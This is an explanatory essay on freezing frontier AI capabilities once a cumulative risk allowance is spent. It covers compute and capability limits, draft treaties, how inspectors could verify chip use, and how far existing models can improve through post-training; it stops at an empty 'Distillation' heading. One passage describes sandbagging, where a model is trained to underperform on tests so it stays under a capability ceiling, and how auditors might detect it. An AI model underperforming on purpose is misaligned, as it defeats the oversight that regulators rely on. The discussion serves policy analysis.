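# Freezing frontier AI capabilities once a risk allowance is spent

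## What is a capability freeze, and why would a spent risk allowance call for one?

A capability freeze is a rule that bars developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, from training models beyond a set limit on computing power or measured ability. Existing models stay in use. The freeze is meant to prevent catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of a man-made pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Governments could impose a freeze for many reasons, one of which is a spent risk allowance. A risk allowance is the total probability of catastrophe, summed over time and across all developers, that a society or its regulator has agreed to tolerate. Once developers have used it up, the rule requires them to stop training models beyond the limit.

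### How developers build and run a model

A frontier model is a very large collection of numbers that developers set by training. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly after each error. Everything the developer does to the model after that is post-training, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers or actions. Customers pay for inference, which normally leaves the numbers unchanged.

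All of this is arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of an AI lab under regulation, cites a doubling time for training compute of about six months since the early 2010s.

Algorithmic progress has meanwhile reduced the number of operations needed for a given capability, as researchers have found better methods and data. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, gives the example that if compute and efficiency both triple, effective compute grows ninefold. A limit on training compute alone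 would still let effective compute grow through more efficient algorithms.

### How a risk allowance runs down

Training and using frontier models carries some chance of catastrophe each month. The chance per unit of time, given that no catastrophe has happened yet, is the hazard rate. Under a risk allowance, assessors estimate this rate for each developer and count it toward a shared total. Gan calculates that a hazard rate of 1 percent a month gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe over a year. The result is slightly less than 12 percent because the risk in later months counts only if no catastrophe has happened earlier. At that rate, an allowance of 10 percent would last about ten and a half months.

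Oddly, the rule restores none of the spent allowance when a month passes without disaster. An old argument on the forum LessWrong shows why people resist this. *Risk Contracts*, a post that seems to date from 2016, proposed tradeable permits for existential risk, modelled on carbon permits, with a starting budget of 10<sup>-15</sup> for each person alive. A commenter objected that such a budget refills by itself. Someone who drives to the cinema on Friday takes a small risk of dying, but if they are home and unhurt on Saturday, they have lost nothing and have a whole future to gamble with again. The commenter also noted that adding up risks overstates the total. Seven rounds of Russian roulette would use up seven sixths of a budget calculated this way, though the true chance of dying is about 72 percent. The post's author replied that the discrepancy is negligible when the probabilities are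 small, and insisted that the budget does not refill.

The commenter is right that survival cancels past risk, and that anyone deciding afresh should ignore it. But a society that decides afresh every time sets no limit on its total risk. Suppose it accepts a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, survives, and then allows itself another 10 percent. By the seventh such allowance, it has accepted a better-than-even chance of catastrophe, measured from the start, though nobody chose that figure. The no-refund clause is therefore a commitment people make in advance, not a requirement of probability theory. The author's better argument was about the number of people taking risks. If each actor thinks a huge personal gain is worth a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the world, and they cannot easily coordinate, only a shared limit keeps the total risk down.

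### What a regulator can do when it runs out

Four responses are open at that point.

| Response | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| Business as usual | Nothing; the allowance was only advice |
| Slower progress | Reaching new capabilities as fast as developers otherwise could |
| Capability freeze | Training beyond a set compute or capability limit |
| Full stop | Running existing frontier models, as well as training new ones |

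Most people in the field now use "pacing" to mean slower progress, achieved by deliberately delaying the date at which AI of a given capability arrives. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In the passages in Fortune (2026), they ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that pacing would need. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause.

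In the week after the letter, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote a more concrete proposal called *How to pace the US frontier*. Three of its four options would slow progress. One would require companies to reserve minimum shares of their compute for outside customers and for published safety research (70 and 25 percent in the example). Another would let them use only models at least nine months old for AI research. A third would cap the existential risk they create each month, which limits the rate of risk but not the total. The remaining option, which is the simplest, is effectively a freeze because companies would have to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers, leaving none for training. The group regards it as a stopgap until regulators have something more precise.

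A freeze at the current level had already been proposed in 2023. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported on an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter did not ask anyone to switch GPT-4 off. Halts to existing models have been rarer, but Fortune reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were completely out of service for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls.

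Once the risk allowance is used up, development by definition cannot continue as before. Slowing it down would still add risk, though perhaps at a lower rate. Shutting the models down would add the least risk, but it would also end every service that people have built on them. Freezing capabilities while keeping current models running is attractive if most of the danger comes from new capabilities and comparatively little from the models already in use. Software engineers have made the same kind of bet for years.

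### The error budget

Google's site reliability engineers, the staff who keep its online services running, agree in advance how often a service may fail, and they call this allowance an error budget. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, gives a template for an imaginary phone game. A service with a target of 99.9 percent availability that receives a million requests in four weeks may return 1,000 errors. If it returns more, the team halts all changes and releases, except fixes for top-priority faults and security problems, until the service is back on target. Players can still use the game during the halt. Any disagreement about the calculation goes to the chief technology officer. Thurgood adds that the policy is not a punishment, and that "halting change is undesirable".

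Freezing releases works because changes cause roughly 70 percent of outages, so stopping them prevents most outages with little inconvenience to users. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* also counts the "background rate of errors" against the budget, so a service keeps using up its budget even with no new releases. Whether a capability freeze would be as worthwhile depends on how much of AI's risk comes from advancing capabilities, which nobody has measured. Gan's baseline scenario assumes that, at full speed, half the danger comes from advancing to stronger models and half from operating the current one.

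Unlike a risk allowance, Google's budget refills. Thurgood counts errors over the preceding four weeks, so old failures drop out of the count, and the other Google text ends the freeze when the service has room in its budget again or "the month resets". A freeze that follows from a spent risk allowance has no built-in end, so somebody would have to decide what could end it. That might be evidence that the earlier estimates were too high, safety research that makes further training less dangerous, or a new political decision to tolerate more risk.

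Errors are also events that a server logs and anyone can count. A 1 percent chance of catastrophe leaves no trace if the catastrophe doesn't happen, so every risk counted against the allowance is somebody's estimate. If the catastrophe does happen, it is too late for a review. The AI Futures Project wants forward-looking assessments for this reason, since checking after the fact is useless when "a single failure is irreversible and unacceptable".

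A freeze has to begin while part of the catastrophe allowance remains, because that remainder must cover the models that stay in service. A regulator who waits until the allowance reaches zero must either order a full stop or break the rule. Google can start its freeze after its budget is gone because the overspend is some failed requests in a game.

### Risk limits in law and company policy

Other dangerous industries put numbers on acceptable risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, and the British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) adds that US reactor operators must show a risk of core damage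 below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. These limits are all rates. A reactor that ran safely last year starts this year under the same limit, and the industry never has to stop because its running total of risk has grown too high.

Koessler and colleagues wanted something similar for AI, and their paper is the usual starting point for the idea. They distinguished limits by what each one measures. A compute threshold is easy to check early in development, but training compute is a very imperfect proxy for danger, so they recommended it only as a first filter. A capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, is a better proxy. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood of a given harm. In principle it is the right measure, because it ties a company's conduct to what society cares about and leaves less room for motivated reasoning about what is acceptable.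 But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a hard limit gives companies a reason to produce low ones. They therefore advised using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. They also thought regulators had more legitimacy than companies to set the acceptable level of risk.

Unreliable risk estimates are a bigger problem for a cumulative allowance, because errors in the monthly estimates change the date of the halt. The 10 percent allowance that lasts ten and a half months at 1 percent a month would last nearly nine years at a tenth of that rate, and serious forecasters disagree by more than a factor of ten. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises this objection, but concedes that by the time concrete evidence exists it may be too late. The indirect method that Koessler and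 colleagues recommend is the most workable reply. A regulator could use the allowance once, with all its uncertainty, to choose the capability level at which training must stop, and then enforce that level. The regulator would give up the running tally of risk, so the limit would no longer change from month to month unless the regulator redid the calculation.

No known law or company policy ties a freeze to a cumulative total of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None of the frameworks expressed risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, and most lacked a clear, binding commitment to halt development if safeguards fell short. *CENTRY* (2026) uses the technical term *risk budget* more narrowly, for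 the permitted risk of a single AI system, divided among its data, hardware and models.

Many developers assess marginal risk, meaning the danger a new model adds to a baseline, which may be a competitor's model or the company's own last one. Each time the baseline moves to a newer model, the risk that model added stops counting against the allowance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that the absolute level of risk can then climb across the industry without anyone detecting it, and lists tracking that accumulation as an unsolved problem.

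Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, a firmer rule than most, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July 2026 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy requires a report on overall risk every three to six months. It also commits Anthropic to delaying development as needed, but only if the company has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The executive's reasoning counts against company pledges more than against a risk allowance, because tracking the total risk from all developers requires an authority above any one company.

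The case for a freeze once an allowance is spent therefore has to come from work done for other purposes: research on risk thresholds, draft treaties that cap training compute, and proposals for pacing. Any freeze built from these parts faces three tests. The first is what it permits, since inference and fine-tuning continue and developers can use post-training to improve their existing models. The second is what gaps it leaves. The AI Futures Project identifies two in its own version: companies could generate and store training data in advance, and their staff could keep making inference more efficient. The third and hardest test is whether risk stops accumulating. Gan writes that a pause removes the danger of moving to a stronger model while it lasts, but that the danger from operating existing models continues.

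## What exactly would be held at its current level, and how could that be checked?

A freeze at "the current level" has to limit a quantity that inspectors can measure and that developers can predict before they exceed the limit. Existing proposals use four such quantities: the compute in one training run, a model's score on tests, the share of a company's compute that may go to research, and the time a determined team would need to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. A developer allowed to keep training under one of these rules could have to give up chips under another.

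### A limit on the compute in one training run

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the articles of an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. For a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the developer would first have to submit its code, data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. Smaller runs would need no permission.

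The draft counts any process that adjusts a model's numbers as training, so fine-tuning and reinforcement learning fall under the limits but better prompting does not. Under a separate limit, nobody may give a model that already exists when the treaty takes effect more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training in a run. The draft estimates that between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights (the trained numbers) of many of these, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, though it could still stop people from altering them heavily.

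The MIRI draft would hold new models below the current level. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Both exceed the draft's limit, and they were only near the frontier in 2025. Nobody could legally train a model from scratch by the same methods to match the best one that existed when the treaty took effect. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what countries already had, and navies had to scrap dozens of warships, but the MIRI draft would let everyone keep their existing models.

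The limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is low, since a training run of that size costs only about a million dollars. In a post explaining the numbers, MIRI says it chose a low limit mainly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. The group also expected any treaty to take one or two years to come into effect, and better algorithms would make a run of that size more productive by then. It admits that even this limit is a gamble. Scher and colleagues would rather have limited capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They limit compute instead because a developer can calculate it beforehand.

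Existing laws use much higher numbers. A reader of the MIRI post pointed out that the EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and California's SB 53 at 10<sup>26</sup>. Neither law bans models above its threshold. The EU requires their developers to assess and reduce the models' risks, report serious incidents and secure the models. California requires large developers above its threshold to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. A high threshold suits these laws because they are meant to impose extra duties on a few big companies, whereas a ban has to stop everyone who could build something dangerous, including a small team with an efficient method. The reader suspected that the legal thresholds were based more on political feasibility than on safety analysis, and the post's author agreed.

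Even adding up the compute takes some judgment. A developer may spend compute on generating training data, on runs it later abandons, or on a large model whose answers it uses to train a smaller one. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) identifies deciding which activities to count as a central difficulty, along with making the count hard to game and not penalizing developers for safety work. California adds later fine-tuning to the original total, while the MIRI draft sets a separate limit for post-training, so the same model can have different official compute totals under the two.

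A fixed limit also becomes less effective as algorithms improve, so the draft bans or controls research into more efficient training and into training methods that could work outside monitored data centers.

### A ceiling on measured capability

A regulator could instead limit what models can do. The AI Futures Project suggests using a single measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from a model's results on many standard tests. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 169. It adds that a five-point rise used to correspond to a doubling in the length of tasks AI could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. A rule could name 169 as the current level and forbid models that score higher.

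A ceiling like this tracks the danger more closely than a compute limit does, and more efficient training does not weaken it. But the developer gets the final score only after training. By the time it learns that it has broken the rule, the model is already on its servers, where a thief could take it or staff could use it. Testing partly trained copies during the run would give some warning. The MIRI draft lets inspectors request such copies and order a pause if they see worrying abilities. With a numerical ceiling, someone would still have to decide how close to 169 a partly trained model may score.

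Companies would also have a reason to want low scores, and might train a model to do badly on the relevant tests on purpose, which is called sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by fine-tuning the model on the tested tasks, which should reveal hidden abilities, and by using AI systems to search the company's research records for signs of such training. It also proposes keeping some tests private so that companies cannot prepare for them. These checks require access to the model and the company's records, so published scores would not be enough.

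A test run in good faith can also miss abilities. Testers may not find the prompts and tools that produce a model's best performance, and someone else may find them a year later. The model would then exceed the capability limit without further training.

A regulator that sets a capability ceiling must make a political choice that most of the proposals avoid, which is whether companies behind the leader may catch up. The regulator could freeze each company at its own level, but this would make the leader's advantage permanent by law, and competitors and foreign governments would have little reason to agree to it. Or it could cap every company at the leader's level. That is easier to defend as fair, but more companies would build frontier models during the freeze, and each one would be another place from which a model could be stolen or misused. If the freeze began because a risk allowance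 had nearly run out, the regulator would have to set aside part of what remained for the companies catching up.

A variant limits the use of models rather than their training. The forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) discusses a rule under which companies may not use models above a chosen level for AI research. In its internal-only form, companies could still train stronger models and sell them. Elifland and romeo rate this about equal to a cap on research compute, or slightly worse, and would ideally combine the two. Since the rule allows capabilities to rise, it would not be a capability freeze in the sense used here.

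### All compute for customers

The AI Futures Project's simplest option reserves all of a frontier company's compute for outside customers, and any chips that customers do not need must stand idle. This rule does not depend on the size of a training run or the ability of a model. The current level is whatever each company had on the day the rule began.

The rule forbids every experiment, so an auditor doesn't need to judge whether a model is dangerous or whether an experiment would make AI more capable. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could impose a rule like this on domestic companies with little preparation.

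Taken literally, though, a 100 percent share is stricter than a capability freeze. A company could not run safety experiments on its own chips or fine-tune a model to fix a fault. The group would like to reserve some compute for safety research even during a pause. Any exception would require auditors to judge which work qualifies, which the simple rule avoids, and the group warns that they would struggle to tell safety research from work that advances capabilities.

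Work for customers can also produce training data for the next model. A model's answers to an outside firm might come back to the company as training data, and the company's own logs of customer conversations are useful for training too. Under the group's proposal, companies would therefore have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Such data would have no immediate use during a complete freeze, but it would accumulate for use afterward.

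The rule's other weakness is that it applies only to companies that own a lot of chips and have customers to serve. A small laboratory that rents its compute, or a hobbyist fine-tuning a published model, falls outside it unless the regulator extends the rule to cloud providers. How much such a rule would slow research depends on how far progress relies on compute.

### Breakout time

A limit can also be defined by time, as it was in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The agreement limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium so that the country would need at least a year to produce the material for a bomb if it decided to build one. Negotiators called this period the breakout time. Other governments would have that long to notice and respond.

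For AI, Scher and colleagues use the term for the time between a group's decision to build superintelligence and its success. A regulator could set the permitted level of AI so that a skilled, well-funded team starting from that level would need some minimum time to build AI with dangerous capabilities, such as controlling its own further development or designing a pandemic virus. If governments need a year to react, the regulator should probably aim for two or three, because its estimate of the time needed could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

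With this definition, a level can be too high even if no permitted model is dangerous. AI models now help to build their successors, so the last stretch before a dangerous capability may take less time than the one before it. Breakout time also depends on how many chips the team can get. A regulator could get the same margin by allowing a stronger model and fewer chips or a weaker model and more chips. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to break out if all AI chips and the factories that make them were gone. They decided against eliminating both because that would also end the use of existing AI.

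If the rule applied today, it might require a rollback of AI capabilities. Median forecasts within the AI Futures Project for when coding will be fully automated range from 2027 to 2030. Those forecasts assume companies work at full speed, and a secret project with fewer chips would take longer. But if the earlier dates are right, freezing AI at its current level would not leave a three-year margin. The regulator would have to take away chips or order companies to delete their best models. It would also have to tighten the limit whenever someone published a better training method or released the weights of a stronger model.

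Breakout time is harder to measure for AI than it was for Iran's nuclear program. Inspectors in Iran could count centrifuges, weigh uranium and calculate breakout time in months. Nobody has a comparable formula for AI research, and forecasters in the same small group differ by three years. Breakout time is therefore more useful for choosing a limit than for enforcing one. Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds in a similar way, to set capability thresholds. The regulator would estimate breakout time, use the estimate to set limits on chips and models, and check compliance with those limits.

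### Three developers under each rule

Suppose there are three developers. Alpha is at the frontier, and its private model scores 169 on Epoch's index and took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. Beta is a generation behind, and its model scores 160 and took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Gamma publishes its weights for anyone to download, and its model scores 155 and took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The regulator estimates that a skilled team would need one year to reach dangerous capabilities starting from Alpha's model, two years from Beta's and two and a half from Gamma's. All these numbers are invented except the score of 169.

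| Rule | Alpha (frontier) | Beta (one generation behind) | Gamma (open weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Keeps its model, cannot train a successor on that scale | Cannot catch up by training a larger model | Same as Beta |
| Common ceiling of 169 | Stops | May gain 9 points | May gain 14 points |
| All compute serves customers | Stops training, sells more | Stops training, may have idle chips | Stops training, probably has many idle chips |
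| Breakout time of at least two years | Must withdraw its model or give up chips | Just complies | Complies, but cannot release a much stronger model |

The effect of the first row depends heavily on where the limit is set. If the regulator banned training runs above California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, Gamma could train a model with five times the compute of its last one and Beta could repeat its latest run. Only Alpha would have to train on a smaller scale than before.

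The common ceiling gives Gamma the most room to improve. The 14 points it could gain would mean tasks about seven times as long, at the old rate of five points per doubling. Once Gamma had reached 169 and published the weights, anyone could fine-tune the model a little further, and the regulator could not test every copy. Freezing each developer at its own score avoids that, and keeps Beta and Gamma at their current scores for as long as the rule lasts.

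Gamma does worst when all compute must serve customers. People can run its model on their own machines or pay another company to host it, so Gamma may have few customers of its own and would have to switch off chips that Alpha could keep in use.

Gamma's model is published and nobody can recall it, so every team can start from it even if Alpha locks its own model away. Under the breakout rule, a later order could therefore raise the margin above two and a half years only by restricting chips. A regulator who cares about breakout time should worry about Gamma's next release at least as much as about Alpha's.

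### Finding the chips

All four rules depend on someone knowing where the chips are. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that this is true even of rules that never mention compute, such as a requirement to monitor models for misbehavior. A company could obey the rule on the chips that auditors can see and ignore it on the others. Auditors therefore have to confirm both that the visible chips are doing what the company claims and that there are no hidden ones.

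Chips are easier to count than ideas. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that compute is measurable and that only a few companies have large amounts of it. The MIRI draft gives countries 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into data centers they have declared to the treaty's technical body. Large data centers can stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters may have to move their chips into a larger center and use them remotely. Each country updates its register at least every 90 days and needs approval before it moves any AI chips.

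Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip threshold based on the training limits. Running efficiently, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A group just under the threshold could therefore complete a run that should have had approval, but a prohibited run would be impractically slow. The same chips would reach the separate post-training limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in only about ten weeks.

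The authors think a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect finding a site with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. The MIRI post says the 16-chip threshold "probably isn't reliably monitorable". New chips are easier to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data center.

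### Telling training from inference

Since a freeze permits inference, inspectors who have found the chips must also determine what the chips are being used for. One clue is how much data the chips exchange. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same model and must keep combining their adjustments, which requires sending enormous amounts of data between them. For inference, a much smaller group of chips can hold a complete copy of the model and answer customers' questions, with little need to exchange data with other groups.

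Inspectors can use this difference to restrict the chips as well as monitor them. Scher and colleagues propose connecting chips with slow cables, so that they could still run models but could not do large-scale training with 2025 algorithms. Their draft also allows for on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. The operator declares what each set of chips has been running, and inspectors can rerun some of those jobs to see whether the results match. If none of this gives enough assurance, the chips must be turned off.

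The boundary between training and inference is less clear than it used to be. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task before the training procedure adjusts its weights. Each attempt is inference, so much of the work of improving a model can look like ordinary use. Inspectors would need to know where the answers went, and traffic measurements alone cannot show that. Traffic could also become a weaker sign of training if researchers found ways to train with less communication, which is one reason the MIRI draft restricts that research.

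Scher and colleagues add that checking that nobody is creating a new model is much easier than checking that existing models are not doing dangerous work, such as AI research. In August 2025 they were not very worried about existing models doing such work, because those models did not seem capable enough. This reason is weaker if models are more capable when a freeze begins.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two kinds of verification. Inference-only verification would establish that chips are doing nothing but running permitted models. Inspectors could repeat a random sample of the declared work, or use zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. Training verification would check that a training run had stayed within agreed limits. It is probably harder, but it would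 allow some training to continue. Lui warns against putting most of the effort into inference-only verification, which many specialists now favor.

That warning matters for a capability freeze because a freeze allows developers to fine-tune their models. A regulator cannot use inference-only checks to distinguish a permitted fine-tuning job from a forbidden one, since both break the inference-only rule. With no other tools, the regulator would have to ban fine-tuning on the monitored chips, or set aside a few machines for it and put inspectors beside them.

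### Auditors and compute disclosures

Within one country, people can do much of the checking. The AI Futures Project wants auditors with privileged employee access inside each company to confirm that compute described as serving customers is used for that. It thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protection might suffice if penalties are harsh enough. AI systems could help audit confidential material, since the auditor can shut them down and wipe their memory afterward.

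Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe an accounting system for this. The company logs every job on its chips, with the hours used, the person or customer responsible, and the model or data involved. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs by whether they could make AI more capable, and anything that helps both safety and capability counts as capability work. About every two weeks, the company publishes the totals, its estimated error rate, and descriptions of a random sample of the projects it classed as harmless. An outside auditor checks the result.

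In one illustration, a company with no restrictions uses 66 percent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 percent for serving customers. Under a slowdown, the research share falls to 20 percent and the customer share rises to 51 percent. A freeze would reduce the research share to zero, or close to zero if fine-tuning continued.

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic system could withstand a company determined to cheat. With additional auditing, they estimate that the error could stay at about 6 percent even under strong pressure. They published the proposal only in November 2026, so the figure is a forecast.

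An error of 6 percent is tolerable if the aim is to slow research down. If the error is 6 percent of all the company's compute, a reported research share of 20 percent might really be 26, and progress would still be slower than with no limit. The same error is a serious problem for a freeze, because a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have 60,000 of them unaccounted for. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, those chips would finish a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in under five hours and one of 10<sup>26</sup> in about 20 days. A single run on 60,000 chips would be harder to conceal from auditors and staff than a thousand small mislabeled jobs, which reduces the danger. Still, inspectors could not confirm from disclosed totals alone that nobody has broken a FLOP cap. They would need to check individual runs or physically restrict the connections between chips.

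Governments that distrust each other would want stronger checks than auditors and penalties can provide, and the tools for those checks are not ready. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the engineers working on them as a small group. Scher and colleagues accept an earlier estimate that built-in chip monitoring able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. They think fitting it to existing chips would then take another one or two years, provided inspectors were already tracking those chips. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that governments agreeing to such a pause now would probably have to switch off their data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check compliance. David says he is not an expert, but the AI Futures Project also expects that countries acting without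 preparation might have to turn off most of their AI chips for a time. An international freeze that began now could therefore start as a near-total shutdown, with customers regaining access to their models only as inspectors became able to check the data centers.

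## What does a freeze permit, and how far can existing models still improve?

A freeze still permits plenty of work, all of which can also make AI more capable. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime, built on the MIRI treaty draft, in which companies could keep running existing models, train small ones, and train others for narrow, safe purposes. MIRI would let monitored training runs use any algorithm that existed before the treaty, but none developed afterward. The think tank IFP wants pacing to move compute and staff from dangerous automated research to serving models, building applications and making AI safer.

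| Permitted activity | Reason to permit it | How it can raise capability |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Existing services depend on it | Models can think longer, use better tools or work in teams |
| Fine-tuning | Customers need models adapted to their work | Heavy fine-tuning can teach new skills |
| Safety patches | Faults and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) need fixing | Training a model to follow instructions also makes it more useful |
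| Narrow models | They pose little general danger | Specialists can teach a general model |
| Small training runs | They are cheap and mostly harmless | Better algorithms get more out of each run |
| Safety research | A freeze buys time for it | Many findings also help developers build stronger models |

### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point gain represents different amounts of progress on a math test and a coding test, so comparing improvements requires a common unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain. Researchers test a model that was trained with *C* operations and then improved by a method that takes little compute. They then estimate *C′*, the training compute that a model of the same family would have needed to reach the same score without the improvement. The gain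 is *C′*/*C*. A method with a gain of 5 raises the score on that test as much as five times the training compute would.

Matching the improvement from most of the surveyed methods would take more than 5 times the training compute, and for several it would take more than 20 times. Fine-tuning a model to use the methods typically took less than 1 percent of the compute used in its original training. For example, researchers taught a model with 6.7 billion weights to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. The model then beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and about 20 times the training compute, on tests of facts and arithmetic.

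These figures are old, and they were rough when they were new. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on other people's published results. A calculator improves a model's arithmetic and little else, whereas more pretraining tends to help with everything. The researchers also did not know how large the total gain would be if a developer combined several methods, which matters a great deal for a freeze that lasts for years.

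### Reinforcement learning on an existing model

The most productive kind of reinforcement learning uses tasks that a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or code with tests. DeepSeek's version scores each attempt against the average of the model's attempts at the same task, so training favors the better ones.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, and estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times the training compute to match it on PhD-level science questions. Across several models and tests, the central estimate of this multiple is about 10, with individual results ranging from 1 to 100. The reinforcement learning probably added less than 20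 percent to the training compute. Scores did not improve on about a tenth of the benchmarks, and creative writing barely improved, perhaps because no program can check whether a story is good.

In 2026, Cursor, which makes coding software, improved a model that another company had pretrained. It started from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with published weights, continued its pretraining on code, and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the score on Cursor's own benchmark rose from 36.0 to 61.3 percent, above Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and just below GPT-5.4 at 63.9. On Terminal-Bench, a public test, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. On a second public test, the new model scored 73.7, barely above the 73.0 that Kimi's own developer had reported. Cursor later used the same method and starting weights to make Composer 2.5, which ranks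 third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

Researchers disagree about whether post-training adds abilities or only brings out those learned in pretraining. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the second view. It argues that because fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples was enough to match an early version of o1 at reasoning, the ability must already have been in the weights, and that no amount of post-training could create an ability that wasn't there. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) offers some support for this view. Its base model had seen so much math and code that it could already propose plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

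The dispute matters to a regulator because, if the second view is right, testers could find the limit of a frozen model on the first day by letting it try each problem hundreds of times and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Later training would make success more reliable but would not add to the list of solvable problems. Cursor's results do not fit this view, because the best of several attempts improved during training along with the average. *Beyond Compression* (2026) found that post-training mostly made correct answers easier to find on the less difficult competition problems, but made new problems solvable among the harder ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise predicts that the second view will hold only for light post-training.

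*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the best scores models reach after post-training rise consistently with pretraining compute. A freeze on large pretraining runs therefore limits how far existing models can improve, but the limit is above their current level, and nobody can measure it well on the first day of the freeze.

Compute is the other constraint. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's published charts that raising a score from 20 to 80 percent takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Developers could manage such increases because they started with very little reinforcement learning. Going from 1 percent of pretraining compute to 10 percent raises total training compute by only about 9 percent. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining,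 another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Elon Musk's xAI appeared to have reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025, and Ord expected one or two more jumps across the industry that would add little to total compute. If he is right, a leading developer could not improve a model much further through reinforcement learning without a training run large enough for inspectors to notice.

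### Distillation

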